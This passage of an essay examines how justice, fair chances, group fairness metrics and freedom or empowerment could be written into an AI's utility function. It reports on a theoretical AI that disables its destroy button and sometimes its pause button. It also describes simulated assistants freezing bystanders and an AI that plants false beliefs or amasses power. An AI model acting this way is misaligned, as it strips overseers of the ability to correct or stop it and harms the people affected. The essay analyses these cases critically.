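The economist Amartya Sen objected that this does not rule out special concern for the worse off, though it seems to. The theorem adds up utilities, which describe how good gambles are for people and need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a person with 10 and a person with 0 have a total of about 3.2. The sum of utilities therefore favours the equal split, though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Atkinson's rule fits into the theorem in this way, because it ranks distributions as a sum of suitably curved utilities does.

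Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being has precise amounts of its own that these utilities could fail to match. Saying that one life contains twice as much well-being as another might be like saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to its height, surface area or volume. If so, one may define amounts of well-being to match the utilities. This may save utilitarianism as a doctrine, but to program an AI, somebody still has to find out how good each gamble is for people.

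The theorem's one strict condition is that concern about inequality must match caution about risk. If the same utilities apply to everyone, (10, 10) is better than (9, 100) only if a guaranteed 10 is better for a single person than a coin toss between 9 and 100. If the amounts were thousands of dollars, hardly anyone would turn down the toss. Yet many people might think the equal world more just, believing that one person should not lose so that another can gain. They have to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and so do supporters of maximin.

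### A coin toss for a kidney

The best-known objection to applying expected utility theory to what is good overall comes from the economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, among many others, discuss it. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates it with a hospital that has one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. It seems fairer to toss a coin than to give the kidney to the first patient. But if it is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, both outcomes have the same utility, say 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the kidney to the first patient, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss the coin.

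A utility function that depends only on who ends up with what, such as maximin or Atkinson's rule, cannot rank a draw between two patients who need the same kidney above simply giving it to one of them. The draw equalises the patients' chances, but one gets the kidney and the other does not either way, so no amount of aversion to unequal results can favour the draw.

The philosopher John Broome made the problem harder by imagining a coin toss that gives a kidney either to both patients or to neither. Each patient would have the same chance as in the ordinary draw, and they would also end up equal. Someone who cares about equality of both chances and results might think this fairer still. But Harsanyi's proof depends on treating the two gambles as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems quite hard to find a criterion that ranks all of these options as intuition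 suggests, and calls the definition of social welfare under uncertainty "still a matter of bafflement".

Broome and others reply to Diamond that a good description of the outcomes would include the fairness of the draw. A world in which a patient lost a fair draw differs from one in which the hospital passed them over. If the programmer subtracts 0.1 whenever someone misses out on the kidney without having had a fair chance, the coin toss still scores 1, but giving the kidney to either patient outright scores 0.9. The agent now maximises expected utility by tossing the coin.

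The obvious worry is that this reply could excuse anything. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine similar replies to three other puzzles. In one, a polite guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle one, but takes the smallest when offered only the smallest and the middle one. These choices look inconsistent until the middle slice is redescribed as "the second-largest" in the first case and "the largest" in the second. But then the two menus no longer share the relevant options, so the consistency rule holds only because it no longer rules anything out. They conclude that redescription works better in some cases than in others and is not an easy solution.

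The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz readily accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he argues that a utility function should represent everything an agent ultimately cares about, and that there was never a good reason to assume this meant only material goods. This seems right for Bostrom's programmer, who wants to score whole possible worlds, since how the patient got the kidney is also part of the world. But it also means that expected utility theory doesn't help the programmer decide what counts as a fair draw or how large the penalty should be.

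The penalty is hard to code because it depends on a modal feature, meaning something that could have happened. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, argues that common intuitions about fair chances rest on such features. Examining the two patients afterwards would not reveal whether the one without a kidney could have got it. The program has to know what the chances were, which is complicated for a very capable AI. If the AI can predict how a coin will land, it knows who will get the kidney when it chooses the coin, so it is choosing between the patients, even though the draw looks fair to them.

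A more technical problem also arises when outcomes include facts about their own chances, such as losing a fair draw. Expected utility theory measures the value of outcomes by comparing gambles between them, including gambles in which one outcome is certain. But nobody can be certain to lose a fair draw, because the draw would then not be fair, so some of the comparisons that the measurement relies on make no sense.

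Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a different solution, which treats chances as goods in their own right. A 50% chance of a kidney may then be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If it were worth 0.6, a coin toss would give the two patients 1.2 between them, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one of them outright. But on another theory of risk they discuss, a cautious patient might value the same chance at only 0.25, so the toss would be worth 0.5 in total and giving the kidney outright would be better. A programmer who wanted to justify fair draws this way would therefore need to know a good deal about people's attitudes to risk.

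### Equal treatment by a risk score

Courts, banks and employers each judge large numbers of people by a single procedure, which may treat different groups unequally. Statisticians have proposed exact definitions of fairness between groups, many of which became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS. This tool, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 according to how likely they are to commit another crime.

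Journalists at ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a high-risk score, while black defendants who reoffended were only about half as likely as white ones to have had a low-risk score. The mistakes therefore tended to harm black defendants and favour white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

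Both sides were right about the numbers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same data to show that their conflicting results were almost unavoidable. Among the 6,150 defendants in the analysis, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally reliable for both must have different error rates for each.

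The reason is a simple identity. Let p be a group's base rate and let the precision be the share of high-risk people who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk score, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk score. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in another, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in the group with the higher base rate and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in the other.

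Suppose each group has 1,000 members. In the 50% group, 500 people reoffend and the tool identifies 400 of them. For four fifths of its high-risk scores to be correct, it must also give 100 high-risk scores by mistake, which affects 20% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the 20% group, 200 people reoffend and the tool identifies 160 of them. It must then make 40 such mistakes, which affects 5% of the 800 people who do not reoffend.

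A court could make the false positive rates equal, but only by making high-risk scores more accurate in one group than in the other. If it wrongly labelled another 120 members of the 20% group, both groups would have a rate of 20%. This would be pure levelling down, and a high-risk score in that group would then be right only half the time. If the court instead cut the mistakes in the 50% group from 100 to 25 without missing any more reoffenders, both rates would be 5%. A high-risk score would then be right 94% of the time in that group and 80% in the other, so a judge would have reason to treat the same score differently in the two groups.

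Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated, so that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that the people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

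A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of the people who reoffend and z the average score of those who do not. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × z. Rearranging gives p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × z. If y and z are the same for both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and z is 0, which is perfect prediction.

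Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges who estimate risks as well as to computers. Researchers proved these impossibility theorems soon after they began to formalise fairness, which gives some support to Eckersley's guess about why there are so many about happiness.

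### Are equal error rates a requirement of justice?

These theorems would rule out justice only if justice required meeting all of the conditions at once, which is doubtful. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up.

There is a good argument that equal false positive rates are not a requirement in themselves. Suppose every defendant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and a court knows which and labels only the 80% defendants as high-risk. One group has 500 members of each kind. On average, 500 of its members do not reoffend, and 100 of these have the high-risk label, so the false positive rate is 20%. Another group has 100 members at 80% and 900 at 20%. On average, 740 of its members do not reoffend, and 20 of these have the label, so the rate is less than 3%.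 The court has treated people with the same risk in the same way and made no avoidable mistakes, so it is hard to see whom it has wronged.

Calibration is not enough for justice either. A court could give every member of one group a score of 50% and every member of the other a score of 20% because those are the groups' base rates. The scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but the court would be ignoring everything about the individual defendants. The base rates are also open to question. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such tools predict future arrest, which is only a proxy for future crime. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, a perfectly calibrated score will reflect the resulting difference in arrests.

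The effect of these errors also depends on what happens to people with a high score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives them a longer sentence. If the sentence is 12 months longer, the false positive rates of 20% and 5% mean that people who would not have reoffended serve an extra 2.4 months on average in one group and 0.6 in the other. If a high score leads to help with housing or addiction instead, the same errors give more people in the first group a benefit they did not need. Which conditions are reasonable may also depend on the setting. Chouldechova finds it difficult to justify labelling the same share of each group as high-risk, but thinks equal shares may be desirable in hiring or university admissions, where the law sometimes requires them.

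So a programmer who wants equal treatment cannot look up the right metric, because the choice depends on what the decision is for and how the data were produced. Even if the programmer chooses well, a powerful AI could satisfy the metric in unwelcome ways. If its goal were to meet all three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, their theorem implies that it would have to make people perfectly predictable, perhaps through constant surveillance, or make the base rates equal. It could equalize the rates by arresting more people from the group with the lower rate just as well as by preventing crime in the other.

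### Justice that depends on the past

Social welfare functions and fairness metrics both leave out much of what people mean by justice. Suppose Ann has 100 and Bob has 200. Every inequality-averse formula would rank 150 each higher. But if both could choose their hours and Bob worked twice as long at the same job, many people would say he deserves the extra 100. If Bob stole half his money from Ann, they would want him to return all 100, not just the 50 that would leave the two with equal amounts.

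According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists separate people's circumstances, such as race or social background, from things they may be held responsible for, such as effort. One method is to compare the average incomes of groups with different circumstances. Another is to measure how far the actual distribution is from one in which only effort makes a difference. Researchers have also used machine learning to find which circumstances matter most. These methods make desert measurable to some extent, but somebody has to draw the line between circumstances and effort. A person's willingness to work hard may come from their upbringing, and if everything counts as a circumstance, nobody deserves more than anybody else.

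Robert Nozick, the philosopher who invented the experience machine, rejected the idea that a just distribution has to fit a pattern. He thought people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it justly from nature or received it from somebody who was entitled to it, for instance as a gift or in a trade. Otherwise, justice may require rectification. His best-known example starts from whatever distribution you think is just. A million fans then each gladly pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, which leaves him $250,000 richer. If the original distribution was equal, the new one scores lower under Atkinson's rule for any ε above zero. Nozick asks how an injustice could have come about when everybody was free to do what they liked with their own money.

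Critics of Nozick can answer that large fortunes give their owners power over other people, however the owners acquired them. But even people who reject his theory usually agree that theft matters and that returning stolen property is different from redistribution. If they are right, two worlds that now have the same people, goods and feelings can differ in how just they are because of how people acquired the goods.

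A utility function can still account for justice, because a possible world includes its past, but the program can't evaluate a world from its present state alone. It would need a record of how everyone came to own what they have. Most such records are incomplete, and much of the world's land changed hands by force at some point. Rectifying an injustice is harder still, since it depends on what people would have had if the injustice had never happened. After a few generations, many of the people now alive would not have been born without it. In both the fair draw and the stolen field, the code has to evaluate events that did not take place.

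A very capable AI would also be an unusually hard case for Nozick's theory. Nozick treated entitlements as limits on what anyone may do, not as something to maximise, so an AI could respect them perfectly while pursuing some other goal. If it were much better at trading and negotiating than any human, it might come to own almost everything through exchanges that everyone involved had freely agreed to. Nozick added that taking things out of common ownership must not leave others worse off than they would otherwise have been, but a sufficiently productive AI could easily compensate them. Anyone who finds this result unjust has to put a limit on the final distribution back into the definition of justice, alongside the rules about how people came to own things, and decide which takes priority when they conflict.

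## Freedom as options and power to act

Nozick's basketball example relies on the fans being free to do what they like with their money, but it gives no way to measure how free they are. A programmer who wants an AI to promote freedom needs such a measure. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, by the economist James Foster (2010), surveys attempts to provide one. It considers a graduate called Jill, whose favourite job is civil engineering. In one possible world she picks engineering from a wide range of attractive jobs, while in another it is the only job she can get. She has the same job in both worlds, and perhaps the same income and happiness, so if she is freer in the first, the difference lies in jobs she never takes. Freedom is therefore a modal feature, like the fairness of a draw for a kidney.

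### Why three plausible axioms lead to counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus, meaning sets of options from which a person can pick one. As Foster presents them, their three axioms are:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
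3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options.

An example with drinks shows why. By the first axiom, a menu with only tea and a menu with only beer offer the same freedom. Adding coffee to both shows that tea and coffee offer as much freedom as beer and coffee. Coffee alone also offers as much as wine alone, so adding beer to both shows that beer and coffee offer as much as beer and wine. So tea and coffee offer as much freedom as beer and wine. The same steps work for any two menus of the same size. Larger menus offer more freedom. By the second axiom, tea and coffee offer more than tea alone. Adding wine to both shows that three drinks offer more than two, and so on.

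The result is easy to code, since the number of options is already a utility function. But Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle", and two cases show its flaws.

The first comes from *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006). Someone who can only travel in a blue car and someone who can only take the train may be equally free. If both also get a red car, one can choose between two nearly identical cars, and the other between a car and a train. Counting options makes them equally free, since each has two. This mistake comes from the third axiom, which ignores the fact that a red car adds less to a blue car than to a train.

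In the second case, which Foster adapts from Amartya Sen, one menu has three options that everybody would consider great, terrific and wonderful, and the other has three that everybody would consider bad, awful and dismal. Counting options ranks the menus equally, and adding a fourth dreadful option to the second would rank it higher. This time the problem is the first axiom, which treats having only a wonderful option as equal to having only an awful one.

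Foster shows that the proof depends mainly on the first axiom. Suppose the other two are weakened to require only that an extra option never reduces freedom and that adding the same option to two menus never reverses their order. The only possible rankings are then counts of options, which may stop at some limit. For instance, each option up to the fifth might add freedom and later ones add nothing. Foster considers counting defensible if one knows only that the options differ, but a capable AI would know more than that. Counting also requires someone to decide what makes two options different. If every shade of paint makes a different car, one showroom could count as offering more freedom than a country's whole transport network.

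### Repairing the count

The simplest fix is to rank menus by the option the person likes best. Three wonderful options then beat any number of dreadful ones. But Jill is then equally free whether engineering is her only possible job or one of fifty, so the other jobs no longer matter. This ranking also makes freedom very similar to getting what one wants, so an AI could increase it by changing what people want. If Jill came to like teaching best in a town where women could only teach, her menu would contain her favourite job.

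One can also combine the value of the best option with the number of options, for example by averaging a score for each or by using the number to break ties. Or one can rank one menu above another only when both measures agree, which leaves some pairs of menus unranked. Foster worries that such combinations are ad hoc without an explanation of why options a person is certain not to choose have any value.

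One explanation is that people don't always know what they will want. Foster therefore starts from all the preferences a person might turn out to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, whichever of these preferences the person ends up with, its best option is at least as good. His example is a film lover, Kamala, who wants dance scenes on some nights and fight scenes on others. With three of his films, the values are:

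| Film | Value on a dance night | Value on a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Some of each | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

A menu with the first and last films gives Kamala 5 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night. Adding the middle film changes nothing, because she would never choose it. This is a good account of why a second option can matter even though she will watch only one film. But the method can't compare a menu with only the dance film to one with only the fight film, because each is better on some nights. No utility function can represent a ranking with such gaps.

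The economist Kenneth Arrow filled the gaps by giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option. If both kinds of night are equally likely, the menu with the dance and fight films scores (5 + 3)/2 = 4, while the menu with the dance and mixed films scores 2.5. This produces a complete ranking, but the programmer has to know the probabilities and whether 5 on a dance night is more than 3 on a fight night. That second comparison, between a person's possible selves, is much like comparing the happiness of different people. Foster describes a special case in which every possible ordering of the options is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it equals or beats. Arrow's method then ranks menus by size, so someone who knows nothing about what people might want again ends up counting options.

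Bervoets and Gravel focus on the problem of the two cars. They rank menus by how much their two most dissimilar options differ. This requires only judgments about which pairs of options differ more, such as that walking and taking a train differ more than driving and taking a train. By this measure, a car and a train offer more freedom than two cars. But in their illustration, a menu of walking and taking the train ranks equal to one that also includes a bicycle and a car, because the extra options lie between the extremes. They admit that this is counterintuitive.

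Measuring only dissimilarity also ignores the quality of the options. Being beheaded at dawn, an example from Bervoets and Gravel, is very different from a train ride, but having that option would hardly make passengers freer. They therefore propose to consider only options that someone with reasonable preferences might choose from the menu. But under this rule, adding an option can reduce measured freedom. Suppose some reasonable people prefer walking to everything else, while the others prefer the car to the train and the train to walking. If the menu has only walking and the train, someone would choose each. If a car is added, nobody would choose the train, so the measure compares walking with driving, which are more similar than walking and taking a train. The programmer also has to decide which preferences are reasonable, which is an ethical question.

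### Interference and the kind master

All these rankings assume that people choose freely from their menus. Foster, following Sen, calls what they measure the opportunity aspect of freedom, as opposed to the process that leads to a choice. Suppose Jill becomes a teacher. Society might have removed engineering from her options because she is a woman, a village chief might have pressured her into wanting what he wanted, or an official might have made the decision for her. Foster points out that such interference can change how we judge the result even if she would have become a teacher anyway.

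A program could notice the missing engineering jobs by looking at the options open to her. To detect the pressure or the official's decision, it would need to know how the choice came about. Freedom in this sense has procedural value, and as with stolen property, the present state of the world doesn't contain enough information to judge it. An AI that helps people choose could also interfere in all three ways, since it might select the options they see, influence what they want and act on their behalf.

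The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone can lack freedom even if nobody ever interferes with them. His best-known example is a slave whose kind master lets him do anything. The slave may have as many options as a free person, but the master could change his mind, so the slave has to keep the master happy. For Pettit, people are free only if they have some control over any power that others have to interfere in their choices. A law can restrict everyone without making them unfree in this sense, as long as the citizens control the government that makes it.

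Some critics answer that the master matters only because he might interfere. One could then multiply the value of each option by the chance that he leaves it open, which would be easy to add to a utility function. But if he is certain to stay kind, this method counts the slave as fully free, which Pettit denies. Another objection to Pettit is that enough people acting together could interfere with almost anybody, so a strict version of his condition might leave nobody free. Besides counting what Jill can do, a programmer who agrees with Pettit has to specify who could interfere with whom, and which checks on that power are good enough.

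### Empowerment, or influence measured in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings that a machine can, in principle, calculate without knowing anyone's preferences. They called it empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition for a sequence of n actions and the state of the world n steps later:

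empowerment = max I(actions; later state).

The term I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including at random. If eight actions lead to eight different states, empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If all eight lead to the same state, empowerment is zero. Suppose a person has two buttons for two lamps, and each button lights the correct lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. The person has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked.

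This improves on a simple count, since buttons that do the same thing count only once and unreliable ones count for less. But it doesn't solve the two problem cases. Choosing a red car leads to a different state from choosing a blue one, unless the programmer leaves colour out of the description of the world. Choosing between two poisons gives someone as many bits as choosing between two careers.

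Calculating the maximum is difficult, so researchers often use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. If Jill has a hundred possible careers but is certain to choose engineering, her choice gives no information about the future, so her effective empowerment is zero. Someone who picked a career at random would score higher, but we wouldn't call Jill unfree just for knowing what she wants.

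### From possible goals to a fair total

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn power into an objective for an AI. The paper is purely theoretical. The AI has a model of how the world works and how people would behave if they had various goals, but it doesn't try to find out which goals they actually have. It tries to put them in a position to achieve whatever they might want.

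The calculation starts with a single person and a single goal, which is a set of states of the world that would count as success. The person's capability C is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise,

C now = γ × (expected C at the next step),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes delay costly. C is zero if the person has no chance of success. If γ is 0.9 and Jill is certain to reach her goal in two steps, C is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she has only an even chance of reaching it then, and no chance later, C is about 0.41. Heitzig and Potham's axioms for C leave several formulas possible, and they say openly that they chose the simplest.

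The next step combines all of a person's possible goals into individual power:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), illustrates this by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The two certain outcomes give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. With the two coin tosses, a person can reach any of four outcomes with a probability of one half, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

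Unlike the formula for C, this one follows from axioms. Power may depend only on how attainable goals are, not on which goals they are. Making any goal more attainable must increase power, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect how they rank. Unreachable goals must add nothing. Together, these conditions lead to a sum with one term for each goal. A preference for reliability means that each term must grow faster than C. Discounting every goal by the same factor should never change the ranking, so the terms must be powers of C. The logarithm makes power add up across unconnected parts of life, as it should. If Jill can reach any of 4 goals at work and any of 8 at home, she has 2 bits of power at work and 3 at home, and the 32 combinations she can reach give her 5 bits in total.

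The third formula combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where ξ measures aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 3 bits each. The sum in brackets is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so P is 2. If one of them has 1 bit and the other 5, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32 and P is only about 0.91. However much power the second person gains, P can never reach 1 while the first has only 1 bit.

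The axioms for P again require a sum that treats everyone the same. The equal-discounting condition leaves only a few kinds of function. Heitzig and Potham then require either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that some losses are too great for an equally powerful person's gains to make up for. Either requirement leaves only the formula above, with ξ and the units still to be chosen. For a fixed population, the formula amounts to applying Atkinson's rule, with ε = 1 + ξ, to the effective number of goals each person can reach.

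Two more formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, and penalise fluctuations and risk. The AI chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect the metric to miss some aspects of power that full maximisation might damage.

### What the metric leaves to the programmer

The axioms determine the form of the formulas but not the values of their parameters. Heitzig and Potham say that ξ determines how well the AI protects a person's "last bit of choice". At ξ = 1, if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to one other person can justify taking away somebody's only bit. But P rises despite that loss if two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one person's last bit against any gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. As with Atkinson's rule, a value that seems right for a few people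 may be far too low for the world's population.

Another problem is that adding a person to the population lowers P unless that person's power is infinite. For example, if a third person with 3 bits joins two people who have 3 bits each, P falls from 2 to about 1.4. An AI that could influence how many people are born would therefore have a reason to prevent births. The formula takes the population as given, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that applying it on a very large scale would raise problems of population ethics.

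The metric also gives every goal on its list equal weight. If a person can achieve k goals with certainty, I is log₂ k, which ranks situations in the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's count. Being able to raise a child counts for no more than being able to leave a spoon in a particular drawer. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the result may be distorted if the list divides some goals into more variations than others. Sen avoids trivial goals by asking what people can do and be that they have reason to value, but somebody then has to decide what those things are. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid that judgment, so a choice among many places to put a spoon can outweigh a choice among a few careers. One of their alternatives is to make every possible state of the world a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

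The model of human behaviour is equally important, since C is the chance that people would achieve a goal given how they would actually act. An AI that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would give people as many options as possible, but people make mistakes when a menu is too long. Heitzig and Potham's measure sensibly allows for these mistakes. In a simple case, they calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. The person would still pick the option they wanted only about 53% of the time, so 19 options may be more than they would like.

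Their AI would also ask for confirmation before acting. If people make mistakes in 10% of their choices and γ is 0.99, it asks once. It would also commit to responding predictably to commands, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. This incentive is especially strong in the earlier paper, which models people who expect the worst action that the AI has not ruled out. Pettit would probably welcome such commitments, but neither paper fully captures his idea of freedom. In both, a person's power depends on what the AI will actually do, so someone whose AI could interfere but never will can have as much power as someone whose AI cannot interfere.

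Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because people who lost its help forever would have less power. In a numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it at any step is below about one in eleven. An AI designed to preserve people's options would therefore take away one that many people would consider essential. Heitzig and Potham don't think this is clearly undesirable, since the AI disables a button only when doing so increases the total power of humans. But their reply assumes that the AI's model and metric are correct, and people would want an off switch in case they aren't.

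### A coding assistant and some bystanders

Ellis and colleagues tested a much simpler form of empowerment in coding assistants, which often suggest a long passage that starts well but then makes a decision the programmer would have made differently. They reasoned that writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when there is a real decision to make. They took attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and cut each solution at a random point. They then used a language model to estimate how likely the continuation was, and trained the assistant to produce the longest piece that was still likely enough.

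In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had this training, and the other was the same language model without it, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (78%, p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and deleted fewer characters from the ones they accepted. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long.

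People may have liked being interrupted less. In a separate test with a language model playing the programmer, the trained assistant also did better than versions limited to 10 or 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so brevity can't be the whole explanation. Still, the training used predictability as a rough proxy for empowerment, and the study measured how useful and pleasant the assistant was, not how free its users were. The results show that leaving decisions to people can make a better product, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could pursue freedom as its final goal.

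An assistant that increases one person's influence may also reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulated world of five by five squares with walls and movable boxes. Each world had a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help only the user. One type of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and another tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The bystander lost influence in the following share of layouts:

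| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants aimed to harm the bystander, but some blocked the bystander's path with boxes, and one stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. Those that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, since they assumed the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's influence. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable kinds of assistant.

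These percentages show how often the bystander lost influence, not how much. They also depend on the comparison with random behaviour. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box that blocked the way. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. If the comparison were with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. People have long disputed whether failing to help someone makes them less free, and here the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

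The obvious solution is to include the bystander in the goal. Yang and colleagues tested this in another 110 layouts by having the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 of them, the original empowerment-maximising assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. The new goal increased it in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. A formula such as Heitzig and Potham's would give more weight to whoever had less power. Either way, the programmer has to decide how much of one person's freedom to give up for another's.

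### A world with as much freedom as possible

A freedom maximiser would have good reasons not to put electrodes in people's brains, because someone who lies in bliss and does nothing has few achievable goals. But these measures don't rule out misery, and none of them gives people a higher score for using their options well. If Jill achieves something she has always wanted in a way that permanently rules out every other goal, her power in Heitzig and Potham's sense falls to log₂ 1 = 0. Their AI would still let her do it eventually, because a goal it never let her achieve wouldn't count towards her power. But it would have a reason to delay choices that are hard to undo, such as having a child or taking a religious vow, and many people think such commitments are among the best uses of freedom.

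The AI would also have reasons to change people. People have more power according to the metric if they pursue their goals more efficiently, and the AI could make them more efficient by teaching them or altering their brains. Other people are also an obstacle. Jill, for example, can't reliably turn a field into a park if her neighbours may want to build on it. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. It might also move everyone into separate surroundings that they could control completely. Whether this would increase their power depends on how many goals on the list involve other people, which is another reason the choice of goals matters.

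If the list of goals is finite, power has an upper limit. A person gets close to it when they could have whichever goal they chose fulfilled almost immediately. The easiest way for a very capable AI to arrange this would be to grant people's wishes itself, but they would then depend on it for nearly everything. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing this dependence by having the AI plan as if it might break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to leave them with abilities of their own. But their formulas count only human power, and they acknowledge that the AI could gain even more power for itself while increasing everyone else's. An AI that could stop anyone from doing anything, but always granted their wishes, would be very close to Pettit's kind master.

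## Human rights as limits on action

At some settings, Heitzig and Potham's formula lets an AI take away a person's last remaining choice if enough other people gain power. Someone who believes in human rights would probably say that the AI may not do this, whatever the others gain. Rights in this sense rule out certain ways of treating people rather than requiring anyone to produce as much of something as possible, so it isn't obvious that a right can be one more term in a utility function.

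### One killing to prevent five

The simplest way to put rights into a utility function is to subtract points for every violation. Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If the penalty is one point per killing, you lose one point by killing the sixth stranger and five by refusing, so an agent that minimises violations would kill the stranger. Raising the penalty to a million points per killing doesn't change the agent's choice, because refusing then loses five million points and killing loses only one million.

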